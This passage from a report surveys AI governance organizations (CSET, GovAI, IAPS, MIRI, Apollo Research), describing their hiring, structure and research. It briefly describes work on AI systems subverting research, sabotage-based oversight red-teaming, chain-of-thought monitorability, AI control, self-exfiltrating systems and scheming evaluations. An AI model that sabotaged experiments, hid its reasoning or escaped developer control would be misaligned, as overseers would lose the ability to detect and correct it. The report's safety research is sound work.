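CSET has also asked people directly about what happens inside AI companies. In the summer of 2025 it held a closed workshop on automating AI research, a subject experts strongly disagreed about. Toner reports that the participants unexpectedly agreed on some points and identified what further data they would need.

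### Jobs and entry requirements

CSET asks for different evidence of ability from applicants who would build datasets than from those who would lead research. Applicants for data research analyst jobs submit both code and writing. Georgetown University's job posting *Data Scientist* (2026) asks for a code sample and a take-home coding exercise after a first phone call, but no writing sample. The data scientist maintains databases, improves the Map of Science and helps design studies. Georgetown prefers applicants who have worked with language-processing software, data on publications and patents, or data in several languages.

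| Job | Minimum education | Experience | Programming | Samples of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data research analyst, 2025 | Bachelor's | 3–5 years, including 2 of quantitative analysis | At least a year of SQL and Python | Code and writing |
| Data scientist, 2026 | Bachelor's in a quantitative field | 5 years of quantitative analysis | SQL and Python | Code, then a coding exercise |
| Research fellow, applications of AI | Graduate degree, or 5 years of relevant work instead | No separate minimum | Not required | Writing |
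| Research fellow, CyberAI, 2023 | Graduate degree | 3 years with a PhD or law degree, 5 with a master's | Python or similar, for technical research only | Writing |
| Frontier AI lead as research fellow, 2026 | Graduate degree | 3 years of research and policy analysis | Not required | Two pieces of writing |
| Frontier AI lead as senior fellow, 2026 | Graduate degree | 5 years in senior public service, or 10 in the private sector | Not required | Two pieces of writing |

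CSET's data jobs are more open to recent graduates than they look, because coursework counts toward the quantitative and programming experience required of the data research analyst, and graduate coursework counts toward the five years of experience required of the data scientist.

Research fellows need enough technical knowledge to read machine learning papers and pick out what matters for policy. For the applications post, CSET also wanted people who understood how US national security agencies work, and it valued practical experience with machine learning. In 2023 CSET also required CyberAI fellows who wanted to do technical research to be able to program and to have skills in machine learning, finding software vulnerabilities or detecting intrusions.

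Research analysts work on a line's projects, and fellows supervise and coach them. Analysts can also take a leading role in the research. McFaul, who is listed first on the 2025 procurement study, was a senior research analyst. Georgetown master's students can start earlier, as research assistants. One 2026 project involved classifying more than 14,000 pieces of space debris by type and by who launched them.

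None of the jobs in the table requires a PhD, and CSET does not ask for a security clearance. Applicants must be able to work in the United States without Georgetown's sponsorship, so people from abroad can apply only if they already have permission to work. This rule may exclude some of the people best able to read foreign sources. CSET doesn't require a foreign language for any of these jobs, although Toner considers languages important, so it probably looks for that skill case by case.

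### A new team for frontier AI

CSET is also creating a team to study frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems. CSET's *Frontier AI Research Lead* sets out an agenda that includes Chinese frontier AI, the spread of AI agents, the computing power that frontier systems need and the prospects for artificial general intelligence. The team will also examine why experts disagree about these subjects.

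The lead needs deep familiarity with frontier AI and expertise in at least one of four areas:

- debates about the safety, security and governance of frontier AI
- practical experience of developing, training, deploying or evaluating large models
- computing requirements, including scaling laws, which describe how performance changes with more computing power and data
- Chinese AI research, policy and deployment

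A China specialist who has never trained a model could therefore qualify, as long as they can interpret technical research. CSET expects the lead to work closely with the data team, but also to use methods such as in-depth interviews. Interviews make sense here because much of the evidence is inside companies.

The new team adds to CSET's older work. Frontier AI is one of four priorities Toner lists for 2026, along with the American and Chinese technology industries, the US government's use of AI for national security, and Project ATLAS. In October 2026 CSET was recruiting a lead for its national security work and still accepting applications for the frontier AI post. Whoever gets the frontier AI job will help hire the rest of that team.

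## GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) are nonprofit think tanks that work only on AI. At GovAI, individual researchers largely choose what to study but must make a good case for their choice. IAPS has three teams, whose researchers start from a threat and work backward to a policy that would reduce it.

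GovAI began about ten years ago and moved its UK office from Oxford to London in April 2025. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 40 full-time staff at the end of that year, up from about 30 at the start. In November 2026, GovAI's *Team* listed 60 staff, not counting affiliates and board members. A little under half did research, and the rest managed researchers, recruited staff or ran fellowships and offices. Ben Garfinkel, the executive director, studied physics, mathematics and philosophy before taking a doctorate in international relations. John Halstead directs research.

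Rethink Priorities, a think tank based in California, launched IAPS and announced it in *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. In April 2026, IAPS still named Rethink Priorities as its fiscal sponsor, meaning the established nonprofit that takes legal and financial responsibility for its work. Rethink Priorities also handled IAPS's operations, and IAPS answered to the Rethink Priorities board. GovAI, by contrast, has its own board and completed its first full year as an independent organization in 2025.

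IAPS hired 10 people in 2025 for research, policy and operations, according to its *2025 Year in Review* (2025). Jenny Marron, the executive director, previously worked at the White House National Security Council and the State Department. Co-founder Peter Wildeford is now chief strategy officer, according to IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*.

### Scholars and fellows at GovAI

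GovAI has two main research jobs. Research scholars visit for a year to build a career in AI governance. Research fellows are experienced researchers on longer, renewable contracts who also supervise junior colleagues and help decide what GovAI should work on. In November 2026 GovAI had 15 scholars and eight fellows, including senior grades.

Scholars have unusual freedom in choosing their work. According to GovAI's *Research Scholar* advertisement, they can do technical research, policy research or social science, advise officials, or start a new organization. GovAI says that some of its most impactful scholars spent most of their time on applied work. Past scholars have gone on secondment to governments. GovAI also credits past scholars with helping to define the field of technical AI governance, probably referring to the catalog of open problems by Reuel and colleagues. Each scholar has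 a mentor and a separate supervisor, whom they usually meet every week or two. Scholars also present unfinished work to the team for comment.

Fellows have more responsibility for a subject. According to GovAI's *Research Fellow*, they work under the guidance of a senior fellow or one of GovAI's leaders. But they have "substantial autonomy" over their projects, their research agendas and the form in which they publish. GovAI also expects them to bring other people onto their topics.

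Most scholars move on, but some stay. Halstead, for example, became a fellow and then director of research. Of the 11 who joined as scholars in 2025, three were still on the staff list in November 2026, including Zaheed Kara, who was by then a fellow. GovAI regards departures as part of its purpose, because former staff take their expertise to governments, companies and other think tanks. In 2025, scholars left for the UK's AI Security Institute and Microsoft.

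The argument for letting researchers choose their own questions is that nobody knows which ones will matter in a field this new. A researcher who has spent months with the evidence may notice a question that a director would not have thought to assign. A 2025 report by Amelia Michael, then a research scholar, is a good example of a useful answer to a narrow question. American technology companies were increasingly interested in building data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and lower building costs seemed a natural explanation.

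Michael compared the cost of building and running a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center in each country and found the totals to be similar. Energy was cheaper in the United States, but construction cost more and permits took longer. The companies were therefore probably interested for some other reason, such as subsidies or a wish to protect themselves against American delays. Her estimates were provisional, because nobody had yet built a data center that large in the Emirates and her model left out the time needed to connect to the grid. Even so, they give officials who want to keep data centers in the United States a reason to look at permits before trying to lower energy prices.

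When researchers choose their own topics, an important question may go unstudied, and one person's departure can end work on a whole subject. GovAI has partly dealt with this by forming teams. In 2025 it set up one on risk management, which studies how AI companies should decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and another on threat modeling, the first step in RAND's evaluations. GovAI is therefore less individualistic than its job advertisements suggest.

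### Technical governance under other names

GovAI lists technical governance as one of six research areas, alongside risk management, threat modeling, the economics of AI, geopolitics and public policy. For fellows, GovAI describes technical governance through questions about what technical work could help with governance, how important a tool compute is, and how evaluations can keep up with AI progress. Its advertisement for scholars mentions the role of compute in the AI supply chain and ways to evaluate and govern the safety of AI systems.

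These descriptions are narrower than Reuel and colleagues' definition of technical governance, which would also cover much of GovAI's work on risk management and threat modeling. Applicants with technical training may want to consider those areas too.

AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but officials cannot tell from a test score how much more likely an attack has become. In a December 2025 report, Luca Righetti, who started the threat modeling team, built a simple model to convert test scores into estimates of that increase. He used historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable past events, and asked six subject specialists and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) to review the result.

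He considered what would happen if AI enabled another 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker would cause an epidemic would rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent, and expected deaths would rise by 12,000 a year, so an average epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people. In nearly every year no one would die from such an attack, so officials could not check the estimate against the number of recent attacks. The reviewers reached similar central estimates, but all of their forecasts were highly uncertain.

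The work needed biology and statistics, and a good sense of how much weight expert guesses deserve. It required no machine learning engineering.

### Measuring how much AI research AI does

GovAI researchers can change their agendas. Alan Chan, a senior research fellow, wrote mainly about AI agents in 2025. His work that year included a proposal for "agent infrastructure", shared technical systems outside the agents themselves, such as a protocol that ties an agent to the person accountable for it. In 2026 he led a paper on AI systems that carry out AI research, an area GovAI had said it wanted to enter.

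In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) asked how to measure how much AI research and development was being done by AI systems, and what the effects were. Most of the available data came from benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. Benchmarks do not show how much work researchers actually hand over to AI, whether automation speeds up the development of new abilities more than safety research, or whether people can still oversee the work.

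The researchers proposed a set of metrics to fill these gaps. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than people. If that share rises, machines may be doing more of the work, but the company might also just be paying more for chips. Other metrics track how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems try to subvert the research. The researchers also proposed a test called oversight red-teaming, in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments and then checks whether its normal safeguards catch the sabotage.

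Chan and colleagues proposed metrics for automation but did not measure it themselves. They recommended that companies and outside organizations start tracking the metrics and that governments support the effort.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) builds on GovAI's proposals and analyzes how human review changed in leading open-source AI projects as the use of AI grew. It also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have reported similar metrics. OpenAI, for instance, has published figures on how often people had to intervene in its agents' tasks, grouped by the tasks' estimated length. The companies did not necessarily take the idea from GovAI, since they have their own reasons to record how productive their staff are.

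The main gap is that nobody has decided what action the metrics should prompt. *Comprehension Audits* reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level of automation at which it would slow down, and Chan and colleagues did not set one either. A regulator could use the metrics to see that automation was increasing but would still have to decide when it was excessive.

The authors' backgrounds are mixed, like the subject. Chan did doctoral research in machine learning, Hilary Greaves is a philosopher at Oxford, and Markus Anderljung came from policy work, including a secondment to the UK Cabinet Office.

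IAPS has also written about automated AI research. *Differential Automation*, which IAPS features among its main research in *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, sets out a strategy for making sure that enough of this automated research goes toward security. The GovAI paper would help an official who doubts that automation is happening quickly, while the IAPS paper is more useful to someone who already accepts that it is and wants to know what to do.

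### Frontier security at IAPS

The frontier security team studies dangers from the most advanced AI systems, especially in national security. In September 2026 it worked on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, on defense and partnerships between government and companies, and on preparing for and responding to incidents.

IAPS's *Frontier Security Researcher/Senior Researcher* advertisement asked for people who could "back-chain from threat models to concrete, actionable policies", which means starting with a harmful outcome and working backward to a way to prevent it. For example, if the outcome is an AI agent shutting down a hospital's computers, a researcher would ask who could release such an agent, what access it would need, and at which point a defender could stop it. Finally, the researcher would find an agency or company able to act at that point and tell it exactly what to do.

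With this approach, the research always has a recipient. A researcher who starts from an interesting technical question may find a year later that no official has the authority to use the answer. But the approach depends on first judging correctly how attackers will behave. If IAPS gets this wrong, it may carefully design a policy against something that never happens, and a team that shares one view of the threat may be slow to notice the mistake.

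IAPS told applicants they did not need a national security background. It ranked fluency in AI governance and technical AI safety above experience in a specific domain. The technical subjects included evaluations, the monitoring of AI agents, and AI control, which means keeping a system safe even if it tries to evade its developers' restrictions. Applicants could also qualify by showing that they learn complex technical subjects quickly. The round closed on September 20, 2026.

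This ranking makes sense even for a team that deals with defense, because its leaders already have the experience that applicants might lack. Brianna Rosen, who heads the team, has nearly two decades of experience in government and academia, including at the White House, according to IAPS's *Brianna Rosen*. Leigh Nolan spent 14 years in national security posts in the US government before she became policy director, as IAPS announced in *Leigh Nolan Appointed as Policy Director*. A new researcher can ask either of them how the Pentagon buys software, but would need much longer to learn to tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

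The institute's 2025 work on "differential access" is a good example of its method. AI models with strong hacking skills could help attackers more than defenders, so the researchers asked how developers could release them in a way that benefited defenders most. According to IAPS's *Research and News*, they arrived at three approaches, called Promote Access, Manage Access and Deny by Default. As the names suggest, a developer could make a skill widely available, offer it only to selected users, or withhold it unless there was a good reason to grant access.

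The researchers produced a framework for making decisions but ran no experiment to test it. Its practical value depends on whether developers can tell defenders from attackers, which is hard because both look for the same flaws in the same software. IAPS returned to the idea in 2026 with a memo on American cyber strategy.

Two of the paper's authors had backgrounds in policy. Shaun Ee had coordinated cybersecurity policy for Singapore's public sector, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) profile *Shaun Ee*. Jam Kraprayoon has degrees in politics and government, according to FAS's *Jam Kraprayoon*. IAPS evidently accepts technical fluency without a technical degree.

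Other IAPS research deals more closely with how AI models work. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people check it for problems, but future models may reason in ways that nobody can read. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* examines when companies would need to coordinate to keep the reasoning readable, since a company acting alone might lose ground to competitors. IAPS followed it in 2026 with *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, on what developers should disclose.

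### Compute policy and international strategy

The compute policy team, led by Amanda El-Dakhakhni, works on chips, data centers and export controls. In August 2025, IAPS's *Researchers / Senior Researchers* (2025) advertisement set out the team's agenda: the scale of AI chip smuggling, technical measures to stop it, China's progress in making its own AI chips, data center security, and hardware that could help countries verify each other's claims about AI systems.

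The list also included controls on renting chips remotely, 15 months before the Commerce Department issued its rule on foreign data centers. This shows that a team studying how China could get around existing controls can reach a question before regulators act on it, though the timing does not prove that IAPS influenced the rule.

IAPS wanted its compute researchers to "put numbers on our answers, even when we're uncertain", and to be honest about the uncertainty. An estimate of how many chips are smuggled is useful even if its range is wide, because officials would respond differently to a few thousand than to a few hundred thousand.

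IAPS was open to applicants from research, policy, technical or investigative work, including journalists and intelligence analysts. Investigative experience is useful for research on smuggling, where the evidence often consists of shipping records and what sellers disclose. Among technical applicants, IAPS preferred those with experience in semiconductors, chip design or secure computing facilities.

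IAPS's international strategy team had four members in spring 2026, when it was looking for a new manager and one or two researchers. IAPS's *International Strategy Research Role OR Research Manager* describes two kinds of work. "Strategic thinking" means working out what countries should aim for, such as which forms of cooperation between rivals would be desirable. "China-watching" means reading Chinese sources and explaining them to English-speaking officials. Researchers need to be good at only one.

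For China-watching, IAPS required strong Mandarin, roughly level 4 or higher on HSK, the standard Chinese proficiency test. It warned that applicants would have to read Chinese policy documents during selection but accepted that even strong candidates might need a dictionary or machine translation. CSET required no foreign language for the jobs described in the previous section. The team argued in one publication that China's 2017 national AI plan did not set a goal of building artificial general intelligence. An American official who believed otherwise might see a race where there was none, so correcting that mistake through a careful reading of the plan can matter a great deal.

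This team is the least technical of the three. Its back-chaining is also the loosest, because no single agency is waiting for an answer to questions such as whether advanced AI could upset the balance between nuclear powers.

### From timing a chip to a bill in Congress

The compute team's best-known technical idea, location verification, is older than its current agenda. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by IAPS in 2024, examines how a regulator could find out where a chip is when its owner may want to lie. Regulators could use the information to find missing chips and decide which buyers to investigate.

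Satellite positioning would not work well because owners can fake the signals and data center walls often block them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. The alternative is to time a chip's replies to trusted "landmark" servers. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 150 × *t* kilometers from the server.

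For example, if a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers away, would take at least 30 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away than it is, but cannot make a distant chip's reply arrive sooner. A fast reply can therefore prove that a chip is near the server, but a slow reply doesn't show where it is. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or the smuggler could leave another computer in Singapore to reply in its place.

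IAPS also estimated that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers near major data centers, at roughly $25,000 each per year, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, a small sum compared with the value of the chips. IAPS thought the system could be ready in as little as six months.

The timeline is the most disputed part. Skeptics point out that major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, replies that Nvidia's documentation shows its processors already contain the encryption key the method needs. If he is right, Nvidia could add the feature to existing chips through a software update; otherwise, the system would cover only chips that companies have not yet designed.

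A bill in Congress, the *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips before export, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. That deadline roughly matches the shortest estimate from IAPS. IAPS claims that the bill incorporated its research, and that a second bill, Stop Stealing Our Chips, drew on its proposal for a program to reward or protect whistleblowers who report export violations. It also says that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan reflected its recommendations on location verification.

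These claims are plausible, but other people were making the same argument. A report co-written by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, recommended a similar approach. When several well-connected groups promote an idea at once, it is more likely to end up in a bill, but it is hard to tell how much each group contributed.

Critics compare location verification with the Clipper Chip, a US government plan of the 1990s that would have given officials access to encrypted communications. The method described here measures distance and does not read what a chip is computing. But IAPS also wrote that regulators could eventually slow down or lock chips remotely if they turn up in the wrong place, provided the chips had the necessary features. Foreign buyers therefore have some reason to worry that location checks will lead to further controls.

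### Getting hired

Neither GovAI job has a formal education requirement. GovAI says it has hired people from computer science, political science, public policy, economics, philosophy and law, as well as from government, industry and civil society. The jobs are competitive, however, and GovAI says its most promising fellows usually have several years of relevant experience. Scholars typically have a graduate degree or professional experience, though GovAI has also hired people with less. Applicants who want to do technical research must show technical expertise.

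Applicants use one form for both jobs. After the written application, they take an abstract reasoning assessment, which GovAI's advertisement *Research Fellow* (2025) does not list. Those who pass do a paid work test at home, and some research areas require a second one. The last stage consists of two interviews and reference checks.

In 2026 GovAI also required fellowship applicants to write a detailed agenda for their first two years, and it listed a compelling research proposal as an essential qualification. In 2025 it had said only that it might ask for an agenda, and applicants had to explain how the job would help them have a large impact. The change probably favors people who already know the field. A good engineer who can build evaluations but has no settled view on which ones governments need could do well on the work test and badly on the agenda.

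IAPS does not ask applicants for an agenda. Its researchers usually run their own projects within priorities that the team and its manager set. Applicants to the compute and international strategy teams answered questions on a form, completed a written task and had an interview, and IAPS then checked their references. The frontier security round was faster, and IAPS reserved the right to skip the skills test.

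| Job | Minimum experience | Main thing the applicant must show | Steps after the application form |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI research scholar, 2026 | None | Excellent work or results, and some relevant expertise | Reasoning test, paid work test, two interviews, references |
| GovAI research fellow, 2026 | None, but usually several years | Established expertise and a compelling research proposal | Reasoning test, one or two paid work tests, two-year agenda, two interviews, references |
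| IAPS frontier security, 2026 | None stated | Rigorous reasoning about catastrophic risks, and technical fluency | Structured interview, references, possibly a paid skills test |
| IAPS compute policy, 2025 | 1 year, or 5 for senior posts | Quick understanding of technical and regulatory detail | Written task, interview, references |
| IAPS international strategy, 2026 | None stated for research roles | Knowledge of AI policy; Mandarin for China-watching | Written task, interview, references |

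IAPS is flexible about years of experience and will consider an exceptional applicant with less than five for a senior job. It asks applicants not to send cover letters or request meetings with the people hiring, so that nobody gains an advantage by knowing the staff.

Some people have spent time at both institutes. According to IAPS, Dave Banerjee, a researcher on its compute team, took part in GovAI's summer fellowship and the IAPS fellowship before he was hired. Neither institute was recruiting researchers for regular posts in late November 2026. GovAI's most recent application round for research fellows had closed on August 16, according to Fundit's *GOVAI Research Fellows* (2026). But GovAI (2026) was still taking expressions of interest from people who wanted to spend a salaried year founding an AI governance or safety organization, with $150,000 in seed funding from GovAI's partners.

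## Technical governance teams at AI safety nonprofits

Leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, believe that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. MIRI's Technical Governance Team works on how governments could prevent that.

GovAI asks researchers to justify the questions they choose, and IAPS asks them to start from a threat. MIRI also asks them to accept the goal of making it possible to stop dangerous AI development worldwide.

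The case for this arrangement is that some questions get serious attention only from people who already think those questions matter. Suppose that after a disaster the United States and China agreed to stop building more powerful AI. Each would demand proof that the other had stopped, and someone would need to have worked out beforehand what could count as proof. A researcher at a general think tank who wanted to spend two years on this would first have to convince colleagues that such an agreement was likely enough to plan for, whereas MIRI employs researchers to plan for it. Readers also know what MIRI wants, so they can allow for that when they judge the work.

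### MIRI's move from alignment to policy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human AI, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that the assumption was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their designers intend. In 2017 it began a new alignment research program that relied more on engineering. In 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that the program had "largely failed".

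In early 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. He thought alignment researchers were progressing too slowly to finish before somebody built dangerous systems. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about AI more seriously than MIRI expected. Chuck Schumer opened a 2023 Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. Bourgon wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse.

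Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She thought research was MIRI's real advantage and wanted more technical work that regulators could use, for example on safety standards. She also expected that persuading government scientists and decision-makers at AI companies would achieve more than making philosophical arguments to the public. In February 2024 she founded the Technical Governance Team, which does much of the work she had asked for. She later left for the Institute for Security and Technology and then founded a project on protecting AI data centers from nation-state attackers, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart*.

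Peter Barnett, who has a master's degree in physics, joined MIRI in December 2022 to work on technical alignment. He has since switched to policy and co-written the governance team's research agenda. One reader of MIRI's announcement wondered whether people hired for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment could make that switch.

Some of the team's work is ordinary regulatory analysis. According to MIRI's *Technical Governance Team*, the team has commented on a Bureau of Industry and Security proposal to make AI developers report on their models and computing clusters, and on US government guidance about the misuse of AI models. In November 2025, MIRI called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, an "exciting step".

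The team has also written about the limits of model evaluations, which can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability but not that it has no more. When a model fails a dangerous task in a test, the testers may only have used the wrong instructions or tools, as RAND's experience with agents showed. According to MIRI's *Research*, the team concluded that evaluations are valuable but should not be the main way of making sure AI is safe. Officials who accept this need something else to control, and the team's main candidate is computing power.

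### Four scenarios and 400 questions

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out the team's research agenda, a list of about 400 questions. Barnett and Scher organized the questions around four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rated how risky each would be. Aaron Scher studied psychology and did independent alignment research before joining the team.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
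|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI projects, and later use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government races to build advanced AI and control its development everywhere | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies continue with little government involvement | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | The great powers hold each other back by threatening to sabotage AI projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

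"Lock-in" means that harmful values or a repressive regime become permanent. The Off Switch is the legal, technical and institutional machinery for stopping AI development, and the Halt is the stop itself, which could last for decades. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the Off Switch now, even though most governments do not yet want a Halt.

No scenario is rated lower than theirs on any of the four risks. The ratings are their own judgments, though, and seem to describe each scenario once it has come about. They list "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the Off Switch, but the ratings don't appear to include the danger that countries try and fail to build one.

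Many of Barnett and Scher's questions would interest people who reject their whole argument. The questions include whether a US president could legally stop AI development tomorrow, how many AI chips inspectors couldn't quickly find, and how to shut down an AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's control. Barnett and Scher labeled the questions that governments or AI companies are better placed to answer, so outside researchers can avoid them.

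They also listed the assumptions that readers were most likely to dispute, including that countries could agree on a long halt, that alignment is hard, and that defenses will often fail against weapons developed with AI. They wrote that their plans would change if these turned out to be substantially wrong. Because they state their view openly, a skeptic can find the disputed premise in a page or two.

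In 2025 Barnett and Scher presented the agenda as their team's view, not that of MIRI as a whole. The distinction has since become less clear. In autumn 2026 Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed an article by Scher on behalf of MIRI.

### How rivals could check a halt

The most detailed answer to the agenda's central question is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress toward AI that far surpasses people. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone.

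The draft measures the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, called floating-point operations (FLOP). It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but let people keep using existing models. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the proposed limit to train.

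Inspectors can't count a rival's computing operations from outside, so the plan depends on controlling chips. Governments would first find existing chips through company reports, supply-chain records, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They would then move the chips to monitored facilities, where inspectors would check whether they were training new models or running old ones. Outside these facilities, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

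An H100 performs roughly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second at full speed. Sixteen of them running at half speed would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, so a small group could pass it in secret. The same chips would need about two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. The chip limit is therefore much better at preventing violations of the ban than at preventing evasion of monitoring.

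The ban would also weaken over time, because better algorithms and data produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research too, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. This is probably the hardest part of the plan to verify, because a few researchers with a new idea leave little for inspectors to find, whereas a data center uses a great deal of electricity.

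*Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025), a notice about the team's eight-week fellowship, suggested several research projects. One would look for signals that distinguish AI training from other heavy computing when the owner is trying to hide it. Another would severely limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data with the outside, so that nobody could secretly join them into a large cluster. The 2022 export rule used bandwidth to decide which chips a company could sell, whereas this project would use it to limit what people could do with chips they already had.

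Scher and colleagues acknowledged that their agreement would sacrifice some benefits of AI, give up the American lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors and carry some risk of authoritarian abuse. They believed it would work technically if countries adopted it immediately, but accepted that the political will did not exist. By autumn 2026, according to MIRI, AI company chief executives and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown. These calls are far from a treaty, but they make research on verifying one more relevant.

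Researchers can do some of this work without supporting a halt. For example, the location checks that IAPS proposed for catching chip smugglers could also help inspectors track chips during a halt.

### Hiring people who share a goal

MIRI advertises a *Technical Governance Researcher* job that pays $120,000 to $200,000 a year and lists no degree requirement. It is especially interested in people with a strong background in AI safety who also know about chips, policy or safety research in general. Experience building or testing advanced models is a bonus. MIRI also looks for people willing to work toward its goals, which it sums up as "the world needs to build an Off Switch for AI".

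This commitment is weaker than it may sound. An Off Switch gives governments the option to halt AI development, and Barnett and Scher argue that it would help against terrorism and other dangers even if AI never threatened human survival. A person who opposed a halt today could support an Off Switch in good faith. But MIRI's larger objective is to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI, and a researcher there who thought a shutdown was a mistake would be helping to bring it about.

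MIRI also advertised for a policy specialist in Washington. The role had the same goal as the researcher's but needed different skills. MIRI wanted experience in government or a record of winning policy changes, and did not require much previous work on AI safety. Applicants did have to know MIRI's worldview well enough to decide whether they wanted to "push hard for the team".

A team that shares a goal does not have to argue about it before each project, which helps it meet agencies' deadlines for comments on draft rules. A shared goal also makes it easier for a manager to trust someone to attend a private meeting alone. Some of the MIRI team's dealings with policymakers and other researchers are private, according to MIRI's *Manager (Technical Governance Team)*.

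The drawback is that colleagues who agree about the danger may all overlook the same weakness. Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to join their draft treaty once they understand the risks, and would use incentives or sanctions to bring in those that hold out. A colleague who thought the danger exaggerated would probably have objected that a government can understand a risk and still prefer to leave others to reduce it. Scher and colleagues discuss the obstacles to an agreement, but they go into much more detail about finding chips than about persuading reluctant governments.

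MIRI profiles four people on the team's staff page, including Thiergart. They studied psychology, physics, computer science and symbolic systems, and David Abecassis was lead designer of the video game *Teamfight Tactics* before he turned to AI. Because the team doesn't require a degree, its members' educations vary, but all four had taken part in the MATS training program, so they came into the field by much the same route.

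MIRI's manager reviews the team's work before publication, partly to check that it fits MIRI's broader goals. A researcher who found that nobody could verify a halt might worry about that review. But MIRI published Thiergart's dissent from its new strategy and let her found a team, so its staff can evidently disagree about methods.

Credibility is a harder problem, because an official who opposes a halt can easily dismiss technical research from an organization that campaigns for one. In May 2024, MIRI's communications manager wrote that it might be "discounted or uninvited in the short term" but would keep a reputation for honesty. She argued that many other organizations already offered compromise, and that only the full message would persuade governments to take such drastic action. When a reader worried that MIRI would lose all credibility if alignment turned out to be easier than it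 claimed, a MIRI employee agreed that people should then trust MIRI less and those who had been right more.

The answer is candid, but it suits a campaign better than technical research. Whether an inspector can detect AI training on a chip doesn't depend on how likely extinction is, but an official who has dismissed MIRI may never read its work on the subject. One remedy is to publish where people who don't share MIRI's view will check the work. The team had six new papers for a 2026 conference, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026).

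Other critics doubt that MIRI revises its beliefs. In an online discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one quoted Clara Collier's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Collier pointed out that AI technology had changed completely since 2008 while MIRI's central argument had not. A MIRI employee replied that the argument never depended on the technology, because any sufficiently capable system would be very hard to make safe. If the employee is wrong, MIRI's staff will find it harder to notice because they were selected for accepting the argument.

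MIRI's hiring experience is some evidence against requiring candidates to share an employer's views already. For its first communications jobs, MIRI looked for excellent writers who argued soundly and agreed with it about AI risk, and it had trouble finding them. It came to think that explaining AI risk to a good writer was easier than teaching someone who already agreed to write well. The same may be true of chip engineers, who could probably learn the case for an Off Switch faster than someone already convinced of it could learn chip design.

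### Governance staff who work beside evaluators

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, which means pursuing their own goals while hiding this from the people in charge. Its governance team works alongside the staff who study scheming, run evaluations and develop monitoring. Unlike the other organizations in this section, Apollo calls itself a startup and offers employees equity, which a nonprofit can't do.

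According to Apollo Research's *Governance Researcher (Expression of Interest)*, the team has three research priorities. The first is how people could lose control of AI and how to prevent it. The second is internal deployment, a company's use of AI systems inside its own business. A company may rely on its most capable models for months before releasing them, and rules that apply only at release don't cover this use. The third is the automation of AI research, including the point at which companies hand that research over to AI systems.

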